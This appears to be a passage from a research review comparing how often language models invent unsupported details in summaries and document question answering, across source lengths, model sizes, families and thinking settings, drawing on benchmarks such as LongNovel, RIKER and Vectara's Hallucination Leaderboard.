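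Llama 3.1 8B falls below 50% because the researchers counted unusable answers as wrong. At 64k and above, it never gave a valid score, but repeated itself or wrote a new summary. Unusable answers may also explain why MiniCheck-7B passed fewer good summaries as the sources grew while still catching almost no bad ones. MiniCheck is designed to check single sentences, and here it had to judge a whole summary at once. Its limited context window can't be the main problem, since it caught only 2% of bad summaries at 16k.

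The researchers conclude that detection gets worse as the source gets longer, and many of the detectors did get worse, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher balanced accuracy at 100k (83%) than at 16k (78.5%). The trained Qwen3-8B barely changed, with 77% at 16k and 76% at 100k, although its training examples were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. It caught about as many bad summaries as the trained Qwen3-32B, so a detector's training seems to matter more here than its parameter count. However, both Qwen models were trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test, so they might do worse on other material.

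Each percentage at the two longest lengths is based on 50 summaries, so small differences between those lengths mean little. GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy fell from 81% at 64k to 74% at 100k, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (73% to 88% and 65% to 82%). Newer models were available by late 2026 and would probably do better.

Prompt order also affects accuracy. Placing the summary before the source instead of after it lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's balanced accuracy at 64k from 68% to 40%, but GPT-5.2-chat's by only 3 points.

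Some kinds of error are much harder to detect than others. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events, which a detector can't find by checking one passage. Even a wrong number can be hard to catch if it appears elsewhere in the source. In one of the Chinese novels, an emperor sends 70,000 men to a distant war and leads 40,000 against a rebellion at home. One summary listed the second army as 70,000 men, and DeepSeek-V4 gave the summary full marks.

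*LongNovel* doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. By its counts, planted errors account for 48% of the bad summaries at 16k, 61% at 32k, 54% at 64k and 40% at 100k. Detectors usually catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, so the changing mix could explain some of the changes in the table. The condensed human summaries also grow from about 900 words at the shortest length to 1,500 at the longest, which gives a detector more to check. The source lengths are also approximate, because token counts depend on the tokenizer. The researchers used Qwen3's tokenizer, and the "100k" sources average 140,000 tokens with GPT-4o's.

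### How a worse detector can make a model look better

If a detector catches a smaller share of the summaries with unsupported details as the source gets longer, the observed rate of such summaries can fall while the true rate rises.

The next table uses the *LongNovel* error rates in the detector-error formula to show what each detector would report for a hypothetical model. In the first results column, 20% of the model's summaries of 16k sources are bad. The other two columns are for 100k sources, with true rates of 20% and 30%.

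| Detector | 16k, true rate 20% | 100k, true rate 20% | 100k, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 31% | 40% | 44% |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the detector, the model would seem to improve from 17% to 12% even though it had become 50% more likely to write a bad summary. With GPT-5.2-chat, which passes fewer good summaries at 100k, the model would seem to get much worse even if nothing had changed.

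Comparing a small model with a large one at a single length avoids much of this, if the detector treats both models' summaries alike. The observed gap is then the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1, where s is the share of bad summaries caught and c is the share of good ones passed. With DeepSeek-V3 as the detector, that factor is 0.51 at 16k and 0.34 at 100k, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.1 points at the shorter length and 3.4 at the longer one. A tester might conclude that model size matters less for long sources, when only the detector's accuracy had changed.

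The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend can remove this distortion, but the tester needs separate estimates of s and c for each length, so estimates from short articles can't be used for novels. For GLM-4-9B-chat at 64k, s + c − 1 is zero and no correction is possible, because the detector's output contains no information about which summaries are bad.

### Designs that hold other things fixed

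Testers can also try to change only the length of the source, most simply by adding irrelevant text around the same evidence. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that depend on two short paragraphs, then padded the input from about 250 tokens to 3,000. They kept the question, evidence and correct answer the same and controlled where the two paragraphs appeared. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%.

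A model might fail such a test because it can't find the evidence or because it can't use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated these causes by also asking models to recite the evidence word for word. With inputs padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but it answered far fewer of them correctly than without padding. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space.

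Padding is artificial because real documents are rarely a few relevant paragraphs surrounded by unrelated text. The choice of padding also affects the result. Levy and colleagues found that passages from unrelated books mostly hurt performance more than paragraphs resembling the evidence, although they had expected models to ignore the book passages more easily. But Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, found that on harder tasks models find a fact more easily if it doesn't fit the text around it.

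Padding can shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the average reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer additions cut it by half. A detector that reasons before its verdict might also reason less when the source is padded.

This design suits question answering better than summarisation, because a summary should also cover whatever text is added to the document. It does work for testing detectors on single claims. Karpinska and colleagues used four collections of short stories and gave models either the one story a claim was about or the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens long. The claims and labels stayed the same, and the added text was real fiction. Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse with the full collection, while the Gemini models changed relatively little.

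A second approach is to cut one document to several lengths. Fiction.liveBench, as described by Epoch AI, has 36 questions about 30 stories from a creative-writing site. Each story comes in several versions, from the original down to nearly the shortest text that keeps the key details. This keeps the plot, genre and questions the same. But whoever shortens the story has to decide which details are key. The evidence also makes up a larger share of the shorter versions, which may make them easier for reasons other than length.

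Retrieving passages before checking a summary keeps each input to the detector short and similar in size, whether the source has 4,000 tokens or 100,000. Mujahid and colleagues found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, then added some neighbouring sentences to each source sentence to make a snippet. The detector scored the summary sentence against every snippet, and they kept the highest score. They averaged these scores to get the summary's score.

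However, the search gets harder as the source grows, and its settings affect the score. AlignScore, one of the detectors, gave the same summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments an average score of 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences and 0.64 with two on each side. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for the summaries, so it isn't clear which score was closer to the truth.

Keeping only the best snippet also assumes that one passage is enough to check each claim. On the court judgments and on science-fiction stories, scores tended to be lower for sentences that resembled many parts of the source, probably because their evidence was spread out. An invented event has no passage about it in the source, so the detector can't distinguish it from a real event that the search missed.

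Results with retrieval are mixed. On the claims that Kim and colleagues collected, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score for identifying unfaithful claims was 0.25 with passages from a keyword search and 0.39 with the entire book. The score was only 0.26 with the passages that human readers had quoted as evidence, which suggests that the model needed more of the surrounding story.

In *LongNovel*, retrieval raised GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy at 64k from 81% to 83%, but it cut the share of good summaries that DeepSeek-V3 passed from 98% to 16%. The procedure split each summary into many small pieces and rejected the whole summary if any piece failed, so even occasional false alarms made it reject many good summaries.

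The last approach is to generate the documents from known facts, which removes the need for a detector. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that invents people, gives each of them six attributes, such as a hobby, and turns these into short biographies. A document can contain any number of biographies, and the documents in their test ran from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The program stores every correct answer, so it can mark short replies automatically however long the document is. It can also delete the answer from the document to test whether the model says that the information is missing. Models can't have memorised the invented people in training, and the text around the answer is the same kind of text as the answer. RIKER, another test of document question answering, also generates its documents from known facts.

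Almost all of the 18 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored nearly perfectly on most tasks at 2,000 tokens, so failures on longer inputs are unlikely to come from the questions being too hard. The test also seems to reflect performance on more realistic material. Across 12 models, scores at 128,000 tokens had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on HELMET, a collection of real long-document tasks. Still, a long list of biographies has no plot or argument, and each fact appears in one place, so a model could do well on one and still confuse the order of events when it summarises a novel.

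## Parameter count and model family in document question answering

The broadest comparison of model sizes on document question answering probably comes from RIKER, a test that generates its documents from known facts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) introduced the method, and *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) applied it to 35 open-weight models, which the paper describes as ranging from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. With sources of about 32,000 tokens, the best model made up answers to about 1% of the unanswerable questions, and the worst made up answers to 78%. Larger models generally did better, but some models of equal size differed by 20 percentage points or more.

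### How RIKER works

A program first fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, and records which optional clauses each document has and lacks. It then inserts these facts into templates that vary in tone, section order and standard wording. Neither step uses a language model. The documents are commercial leases, field reports by sales agents, and staff evaluations, and the same people appear across them. An agent who closes a lease in one document may write a field report in another and receive an evaluation in a third. If the program invented each document separately, it might give the same person contradictory jobs, and it would make no sense to ask how many leases that agent had closed.

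The model receives all the documents at once, followed by a question. Questions about a single document measure grounding accuracy. They ask, for example, for the monthly rent, or for the length of a lease that gives only its start and end dates. Other questions require adding up or comparing facts across documents. Roig reports those separately, because a wrong total may come from bad arithmetic or an overlooked lease.

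The probe questions measure fabrication by asking for information that isn't in the documents. One kind asks about a landlord or tenant who appears in none of them. The program takes this name from the unused part of the pool that supplied the names in the documents, so it looks just as plausible. The only correct reply is "Unknown" or an equivalent. The other kind asks about a clause missing from a real document, such as the pet deposit in a lease that doesn't mention pets.

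RIKER needs no detector because a program marks the replies against the database. This may slightly overstate the fabrication rates of the weakest models, since a garbled reply to a probe would presumably count as a fabrication. Llama 3.2 1B answered only 15% of the single-document questions correctly, and some of its 47% fabrication rate may come from garbled replies.

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next token. At 0 it always chooses the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it more often chooses a less likely one. Roig also ran some models on chips from two or three manufacturers, which made little difference in most cases.

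Roig's RIKER figures below give each model's lowest fabrication rate on 32,000-token sources across all the temperatures and hardware tested. Fabrication usually rose with longer sources. Other tables in the paper use the temperature with the best overall accuracy, so they may show a different rate for the same model. At 32,000 tokens, the two rates never differ by more than 3.6 points.

Temperature seems to matter little. In Roig's 90 combinations of model, source length and hardware, a temperature of 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate 42 times, and one of the three higher temperatures did so 48 times. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. But if temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would have come first only about 22 times, so 0 is probably the best single choice for avoiding fabrication.

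Small differences between models' fabrication rates mean little. Roig doesn't give the number of probes, but nearly all the published rates fit 126 probes asked eight times each. Repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. If the repeats added nothing, a rate of 25% would be uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because they were all tested on the same probes. Qwen3 235B had rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers of the same type. In the first RIKER paper, when Roig changed the questions but kept the documents the same, ten models' fabrication rates changed by 0.7 to 7.3 points.

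That first paper also has results at 32,000 tokens, but they are based on only about 11 probes. Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate was 41% in those results, compared with 7% in the later study.

### Size within a release

The best evidence about size comes from models that a developer released together. The table gives best-case fabrication rates from Roig.

| Release | Fabrication rate by parameter count |
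|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 39.98%, 70B: 49.50%, 405B: 26.51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 47.35%, 3B: 42.29% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B: 25.60%, 32B: 21.43%, 72B: 21.43% |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 57.44%, 8B: 27.48%, 14B: 20.63%, 32B: 21.03% |

Doubling Qwen3 from 4 to 8 billion parameters halved its fabrication rate. The rate fell again at 14 billion, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. It did not fall further at 32 billion, which could also be because the 14-billion and 32-billion models were trained differently. Qwen 2.5's rate barely changed from 14 to 72 billion parameters, though the rate for its coding versions fell from 45.83% at 7 billion to 25.79% at 14 billion.

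Llama 3.1 doesn't follow this pattern. The largest of the three models did best, but the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one. Roig writes that the largest and smallest fabricate at a similar rate, but this understates the difference, since the largest model's rate of 26.51% is a third lower than the smallest's 39.98%. The middle model's poor result may not be stable, because in the first paper, which used about 11 probes, the rates fell with size, from 63% to 40% to 22%.

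*Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, June 2026) covers a longer series of model sizes, with eight sizes of Qwen3.5 among its 91 models. Lewis reports averages over several runs, so the rates are not directly comparable with best-case rates. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In model names, "A3B" means 3 billion active parameters, and models without such a label are dense.

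| Qwen3.5 model | Grounding accuracy, thinking off | Fabrication rate, thinking off | Fabrication rate, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 71.5% | 75.1% | not reported |
| 2B | 76.0% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| 4B | 96.0% | 18.7% | 5.1% |
| 9B | 96.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| 27B | 98.4% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| 35B-A3B | 98.5% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| 122B-A10B | 97.6% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| 397B-A17B | 99.1% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

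This is the clearest sign in either study that size reduces fabrication. With thinking off, the fabrication rate fell from 75% at 0.8 billion parameters to 10% at 9 billion. It stayed there up to 35 billion, then dropped to about 4% for the two largest models. Moving from the 9-billion model to the 397-billion one would prevent more than half of the remaining fabrications, but that is only 6 in every 100 probes. Turning on thinking in the 9-billion model would prevent slightly more.

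### Same size, different training

Comparing releases of equal size shows how much can change while the parameter count stays the same. Roig's paper gives no counts for the DeepSeek and GLM models, but their developers do. DeepSeek lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, for both V3 and V3.1, so both exceed the paper's stated maximum of 480 billion. Z.ai lists about 355 billion, with 32 billion active, for GLM 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

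| Parameters | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | Qwen3: 57.44% | Qwen3 2507: 25.30% |
| 70B | Llama 3.1: 49.50% | Llama 3.3: 41.67% |
| 671B | DeepSeek V3: 26.49% | DeepSeek V3.1: 6.35% |
| About 355B | GLM 4.5: 1.19% | GLM 4.6: 7.04%, GLM 4.7: 16.27% |

The newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from July 2025, fabricated less than half as often as the original. This 32-point improvement is slightly larger than the one from doubling the original's size, but training may not be the only cause. The original can be extended to about 128,000 tokens but doesn't natively support that length, so Roig tested it only at 32,000, near its native limit. The newer model could run at 200,000. The original also has a thinking mode, and Roig doesn't say whether it was on.

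DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell even more in relative terms from V3 to V3.1, reaching 6.35% on Nvidia hardware. On AMD hardware, V3.1 fabricated 14.38% of the time at three of the four temperatures, which is still about half of V3's rate. Roig suspects that an older version of the software running the model caused the higher rate on AMD.

GLM models of the same size, by contrast, fabricated more with each new release, and GLM 4.7 did so more than ten times as often as GLM 4.5. GLM 4.5 Air, which has less than a third of the parameters, had a rate of 3.37%, lower than both later releases. Lewis found a similar increase in Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models. From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6, the rate rose from 10.6% to 14.4% with thinking off and from 8.2% to 28.4% with thinking on. A newer model of the same size therefore won't necessarily fabricate less.

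The change from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 is harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 was 8 points better in this test but 6 points worse in the first paper's expanded test, which used more probes and longer sources. Some differences in training seem to have no effect. For example, the general and coding versions of Qwen 2.5 14B had rates of 25.60% and 25.79%.

The effect of thinking allows a stricter comparison, because the same weights can run with it on or off. According to Lewis, turning thinking on cut the fabrication rate of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super from 69.9% to 2.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 15.9% to 1.6%, but doubled the rate of Qwen3.6 27B. An unreported thinking setting could therefore affect the fabrication rate more than most differences in model size do.

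### Total and active parameters

Two pairs of mixture-of-experts models suggest that total parameter count matters more for fabrication than active parameter count. Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B each have 3 billion active parameters, but the 30B model had a fabrication rate of 36.11% and the 80B model had one of 7.04%, among the lowest in the study. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters, but Maverick has a larger total because it has 128 experts to Scout's 16. Scout fabricated 44.44% of the time and Maverick 28.08%.

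The models in Qwen's July 2025 release suggest the opposite:

| Qwen3 2507 model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 36.11% |
| 4B | 4B | 4B | 25.30% |
| 235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 19.84% |

Here the rate falls steadily as the active parameter count rises, and the 4-billion-parameter model has a lower rate than one with more than seven times as many total parameters. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but they come from one release, whereas Qwen3 Next has a newer design and different training as well as a larger total. Those differences could easily account for its low rate. Its rate was also 13 points lower than that of the 235-billion-parameter model, although it has fewer active and total parameters.

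In Lewis's results, the dense Qwen3.5 27B and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5 35B-A3B fabricated about equally often, although the dense model uses nine times as many parameters for each token. Neither the total parameter count nor the number used per token predicts fabrication well across releases.

### Why grounding and fabrication separate

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts that the documents contain, with best-case grounding accuracies of 91.47% and 90.18%. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated on 3.37% of the probes, while Llama 3.1 70B fabricated on 49.50%. A tester who asked only answerable questions would have rated the two models about the same.

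This can happen because answering a question involves two decisions. The model has to judge whether the source contains an answer, and if so, what the answer is. Let a be the share of answerable questions that the model attempts, e the share of those attempts that are correct, and u the share of unanswerable questions that it attempts. Then

grounding accuracy = a × e,

fabrication rate = u.

The first formula does not constrain u. A model that never declined would have a and u both equal to 1. If it got 90% of its attempts right, its grounding accuracy would be 90% and its fabrication rate would be 100%.

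The GLM and Llama models must both have attempted at least 90% of the answerable questions to get that many right, so they differ in how well they recognise the unanswerable ones. A question about a nonexistent tenant is probably hard because the documents contain many other leases with rents, and a model that accepts the closest match will quote one of them.

Sinha and McDonald (2026) provide direct evidence that a model's decision about whether to answer can change separately from its choice of answer. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, they asked 13 models to copy answers out of hospital reports or say that there was none. They then added one example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable examples. Twelve of the models declined more of the answerable questions, but the quality of the answers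 they still gave barely changed. Three-quarters of the answers that the models withdrew had been reasonably good. The added example made the models more reluctant to answer, but no better at telling which questions to decline.

Roig goes further and calls grounding and resistance to fabrication "weakly correlated", which the data do not support. The correlation is about 0.79 between ranking the 35 models from highest to lowest grounding accuracy, taken at each model's best overall setting, and ranking them from lowest to highest best-case fabrication. A value of 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Weak models tend to be bad at both. The relationship is weaker mainly among strong models, since those with a grounding accuracy above 90% have fabrication rates from 1% to 50%.

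Roig suspects that the developers of the best models trained them specifically not to fabricate. This is a guess, because the study includes no information about how any of the models were trained. Preference training is one of several possible causes.

### Does family predict fabrication better than size?

Roig concludes that model family affects how often models give unsupported details. Roig reports that GLM models have low rates in every variant, Llama 3 models have high rates whatever their size, and Qwen models cluster between 20% and 27%. The paper's table of best-case rates contradicts much of this, with GLM models ranging from 1.19% to 16.27% and Qwen models from 7.04% to 57.44%. According to the paper's disclosure statement, generative AI drafted most of the text and humans then revised it, which might explain the mismatch.

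Family and size are also hard to separate in this set of models. Every GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek model has more than 100 billion parameters, and the three IBM Granite models, which fabricated between 43% and 78% of the time, are all far smaller. A 4-billion-parameter GLM model might do as badly as the original Qwen3 4B, but the study included no GLM model that small.

Only the Llama and Qwen families cover a wide range of sizes. Among the 21 Llama 3 and Qwen models whose names state their total size, leaving out a duplicate stored at lower precision, the logarithm of the parameter count accounts for about 28% of the variance in best-case fabrication rates, and model family (Llama or Qwen) accounts for about 24%. On this evidence, size and family are about equally useful for predicting a model's fabrication rate, but neither predicts it well alone.

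Model family makes a large difference in some comparisons. Qwen 2.5 72B fabricated at a rate of 21.43%, against 49.50% for Llama 3.1 70B. But the gap between the two versions of Qwen3 4B was just as large, even though they share a family and a size. The particular release, with its own training data and tuning, seems to matter more than the family name. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a consistent result for closed models on multiple-choice science questions, where a model's family alone didn't indicate how often it declined to answer.

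Targeted training can also make up for small size. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. It matched or beat much larger general-purpose models at this. Those larger models did not get steadily better at declining as their size increased.

### Tests on other documents and newer models

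Nobody seems to have repeated Roig's study independently. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. Lewis works for Signal65, which is Kamiwaza's partner in developing RIKER and lent Roig the servers, so Lewis's results are best read as an extension by the same group. Lewis tested closed models, which Roig did not, but none from the Claude or Gemini families. With medium reasoning, the fabrication rate was 1.6% for GPT-5.4 and 18.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either model, though Mini is presumably smaller.

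The radiology test by Sinha and McDonald is independent, and it uses real documents. Physicians wrote the questions from the referral, without seeing the report, so 154 of the 614 questions happened to have no answer. The 13 models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of those anyway. In all three pairs where a developer's larger and smaller open-weight models appear together, the larger one fabricated less:

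| Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B: 13.0% | GPT-OSS 20B: 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick: 22.7% | Llama 4 Scout: 26.0% |
| Mistral Large 3: 16.9% | Ministral 3 14B: 18.2% |

Each of these gaps is two to five questions, so any one could be due to chance. They are also small compared with the gap between the Llama 4 and GPT-OSS models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's current line, had about the same rate as Claude Opus 5 (15.6% and 16.2%).

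The Llama 4 models did badly both here and in RIKER, but DeepSeek's results were inconsistent. DeepSeek V3.2 tied for the highest fabrication rate on the radiology reports, at 26.0%, whereas on generated leases Lewis measured 9.5% with thinking off and 0.3% with it on. A low rate on leases evidently does not guarantee a low rate on hospital records.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the game Minecraft, using passages from its wiki as it stood in March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions concerned items that the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour. Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but they were not significantly more likely to decline to answer when they lacked an answer. In RIKER, most of the benefit of size came below about 10 billion parameters, so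 a test with few very small models could easily miss it.

The two tests also differ slightly in how they score a claim that something does not exist. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and so gives no protection. Thakur and colleagues count such a reply as an error because the wiki might be out of date. In RIKER, the documents describe a complete invented world, so a model would be right to say that a tenant missing from them does not exist.

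*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion on 20 datasets of unanswerable, vague or misleading questions, where larger models were little better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, whereas thinking usually helped in Lewis's results. This may be because checking whether a name occurs in a set of leases is a search, which a model can do more carefully by reasoning, while many of the questions in *AbstentionBench* give the model nothing to search.

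RIKER's probes may also be easier than many real questions. All its documents are tidy, in English and free of contradictions, and half of its probe types concern people who do not appear in them. Users more often ask about something that a document covers only in part. *CLADE* (2026) tested such questions on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models declined to answer 28.5 points more often when given a page that contained nothing about the fact than when given no page. The increase was 14.7 points when the page gave only the broader category, such as bacterial pneumonia without the specific kind.

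## Parameter count in summarisation

A model that summarises a document chooses what to include, so even a weak model can avoid unsupported details by repeating sentences from the source. It also doesn't have to recognise and decline unanswerable questions, as it would in question answering. Larger models are more faithful than very small ones, but most of the improvement comes below about 7 billion parameters. Above that, the rate of unsupported details changes little with size, and on one large test from late 2025 several leading models did much worse than a cheap one.

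### From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 on summarising news articles. The paper is mainly about a training method, but it also tested each model as Alibaba released it. GPT-4o checked each summary claim by claim, and the faithfulness score is the share of claims that the article supports.

| Qwen2.5 model | Faithfulness | Completeness (1 to 5) | Chance of an unsupported claim in a 10-claim summary |
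|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 2.57 | 96% |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 3.22 | 88% |
| 3B | 0.91 | 3.30 | 61% |
| 7B | 0.95 | 3.30 | 40% |

The percentages in the last column come from the formula for summary length and are probably too high, because errors tend to cluster. They are still useful because they change where the gains seem to stop. Measured by claim, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters brings the smallest of the three gains, at 4 points. Measured by summary, the same step brings a gain of 21 points, compared with 8 for going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion.

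Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries tend to have lower faithfulness scores, so a model could improve its score by writing less. The larger models don't seem to have improved their scores this way, since GPT-4o also rated their summaries as more complete.

The score has little room to rise above 0.95. On a separate set of human-labelled summaries, GPT-4o gave an average score of 0.97 to those in which annotators found no hallucination and 0.81 to those in which they found one. A 70-billion-parameter model could therefore be much better than the 7-billion-parameter one and still score almost the same.

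*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) tested the same four models using Vectara's HHEM classifier as the detector and found a different pattern. HHEM flagged 45% of summaries from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 46% at 1.5 billion, 35% at 3 billion and 32% at 7 billion. The researchers suggest that medium-sized models have less stable factual grounding, but a one-point difference between the two smallest models is weak evidence for that. The smaller models' summaries also varied more in length, which affects a rate counted per summary.

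HHEM was a poor detector in this study. On a standard set of summaries with known labels, it caught 32% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 21% of the good ones. With those error rates, it would flag at most 32% of a model's summaries, even if all of them were bad, but it flagged 45% and 46% for the two smallest models. It must have behaved differently on the new summaries, so those error rates can't correct the results.

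### Larger models in the same families

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* covers many more model sizes. In the version of 12 August 2025, each model summarised short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, at a temperature of 0. HHEM-2.1 scored the summaries, and the hallucination rates are based on the 831 documents that every model summarised.

| Release | Hallucination rate by parameter count |
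|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 25.2%, 1.5B: 15.8%, 3B: 7.0%, 7B: 2.8%, 14B: 4.2%, 32B: 3.0%, 72B: 4.3% |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.6B: 3.7%, 1.7B: 4.4%, 4B: 2.7%, 8B: 3.0%, 14B: 2.2%, 32B: 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 5.3%, 4B: 3.7%, 12B: 2.8%, 27B: 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 7.0%, 9B: 10.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 20.7%, 3B: 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 5.4%, 70B: 5.0%, 405B: 3.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B: 7.9%, 9B: 4.9%, 34B: 3.7% |

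Qwen2.5 improves ninefold from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and then stops improving. With 831 documents, a 3% rate has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so Qwen2.5's ups and downs from 7 to 72 billion could well be chance. Llama 3.1 improves from 8 to 405 billion, but by only 1.5 points. In the clearest exception, Gemma 2's 9-billion model did worse than its 2-billion model by more than chance would usually produce.

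Size has almost no effect on Qwen3's rate. Its 0.6-billion-parameter model had a rate of 3.7%, about the same as that of a Llama model with nearly 700 times as many parameters, and about a seventh of the rate of Qwen2.5's smallest model. As in document question answering, a change of release can affect the rate more than a large change in size.

Closed models seem to follow the same pattern, though their parameter counts are unknown. GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full had rates of 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.0%. Amazon's Nova Micro, Lite and Pro had rates of 1.6%, 1.8% and 1.8%.

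A model with a low rate on this test may still answer questions when the information is missing. Qwen3 4B had a rate of 2.7% here but answered 57% of the unanswerable questions in RIKER, the test built from invented leases and reports. The ranking of models within a family can also differ between tests. GLM 4.5 fabricated less than the smaller GLM 4.5 Air in RIKER, but Vectara measured a higher rate for GLM 4.5 (3.7%) than for Air (1.9%).

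This flat curve fits an older result from *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024), a separate project from Vectara's. In its tests of open models, factuality rose faster with size than faithfulness did. One plausible reason is that extra parameters store extra knowledge, which helps a model answer from memory but is of little use for summarising a news story. The models it tested are now several generations old.

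### The relaunched leaderboard

By late 2025, so many models had low rates on the short articles that the test no longer separated them well. Vectara therefore relaunched the leaderboard that November with 7,731 new articles of up to 32,000 tokens. They cover law, medicine, finance, technology and six other fields. About half are complex texts, such as a manual that explains which pins on a chip determine how it starts up.

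The prompt is also stricter. The model must use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. The summary must keep the passage's tone, stay under 20% of its length and have no preamble. If the passage is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it cannot summarise the text.

HHEM still scores the summaries, and Vectara still reports each model's hallucination rate alongside its answer rate, the share of articles that it summarised.

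Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, had the lowest hallucination rate Vectara reported at the launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. The difference is too large to be due to chance with this many articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which all reason before answering, had rates above 10%.

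These results don't show that larger models are less faithful in general. DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large are large, and Vectara places them close behind Flash-Lite. Several of the models with high rates had done well on the old articles.

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | over 10% |
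| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

GPT-OSS 120B and Flash-Lite had about the same rate of unsupported details on short news stories. On the new test, GPT-OSS 120B's rate was at least three times Flash-Lite's. Its parameter count had not changed, so the cause must be how it handles the new material or the new instructions. Vectara changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated using these figures. Every model had higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and rates generally rose with article length.

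The prompt's ban on inference could affect scores considerably. If a summary of the Bergen item added that three piers remain open, many readers would accept it, but the deduction would break the prompt's rule and might lower the HHEM score. A model that makes more such deductions would do worse on this test, even if it made no more misleading mistakes.

For much longer sources, the main comparison of small and large models is *CNNSum* (2024), a collection of Chinese novels cut to lengths from about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. *CNNSum* found that large models' advantages were hard to exploit in long summaries, so small models were better value for money. But its main scores measured how many words a summary shared with a human-written one. This is weak evidence about unsupported details, because a summary can share most of its words with the human version and still get a major plot event wrong.

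### Longer summaries and refusals

Larger models might do worse because they write more. In the old leaderboard, Qwen2.5 72B wrote 80 words on average and Qwen2.5 32B wrote 68. If each word carried the same risk of an unsupported detail, writing 80 words would raise the 32B model's rate from 3.0% to about 3.5%. The 72B model's actual rate was 4.3%, so length could explain less than half of the gap, which may be due to chance.

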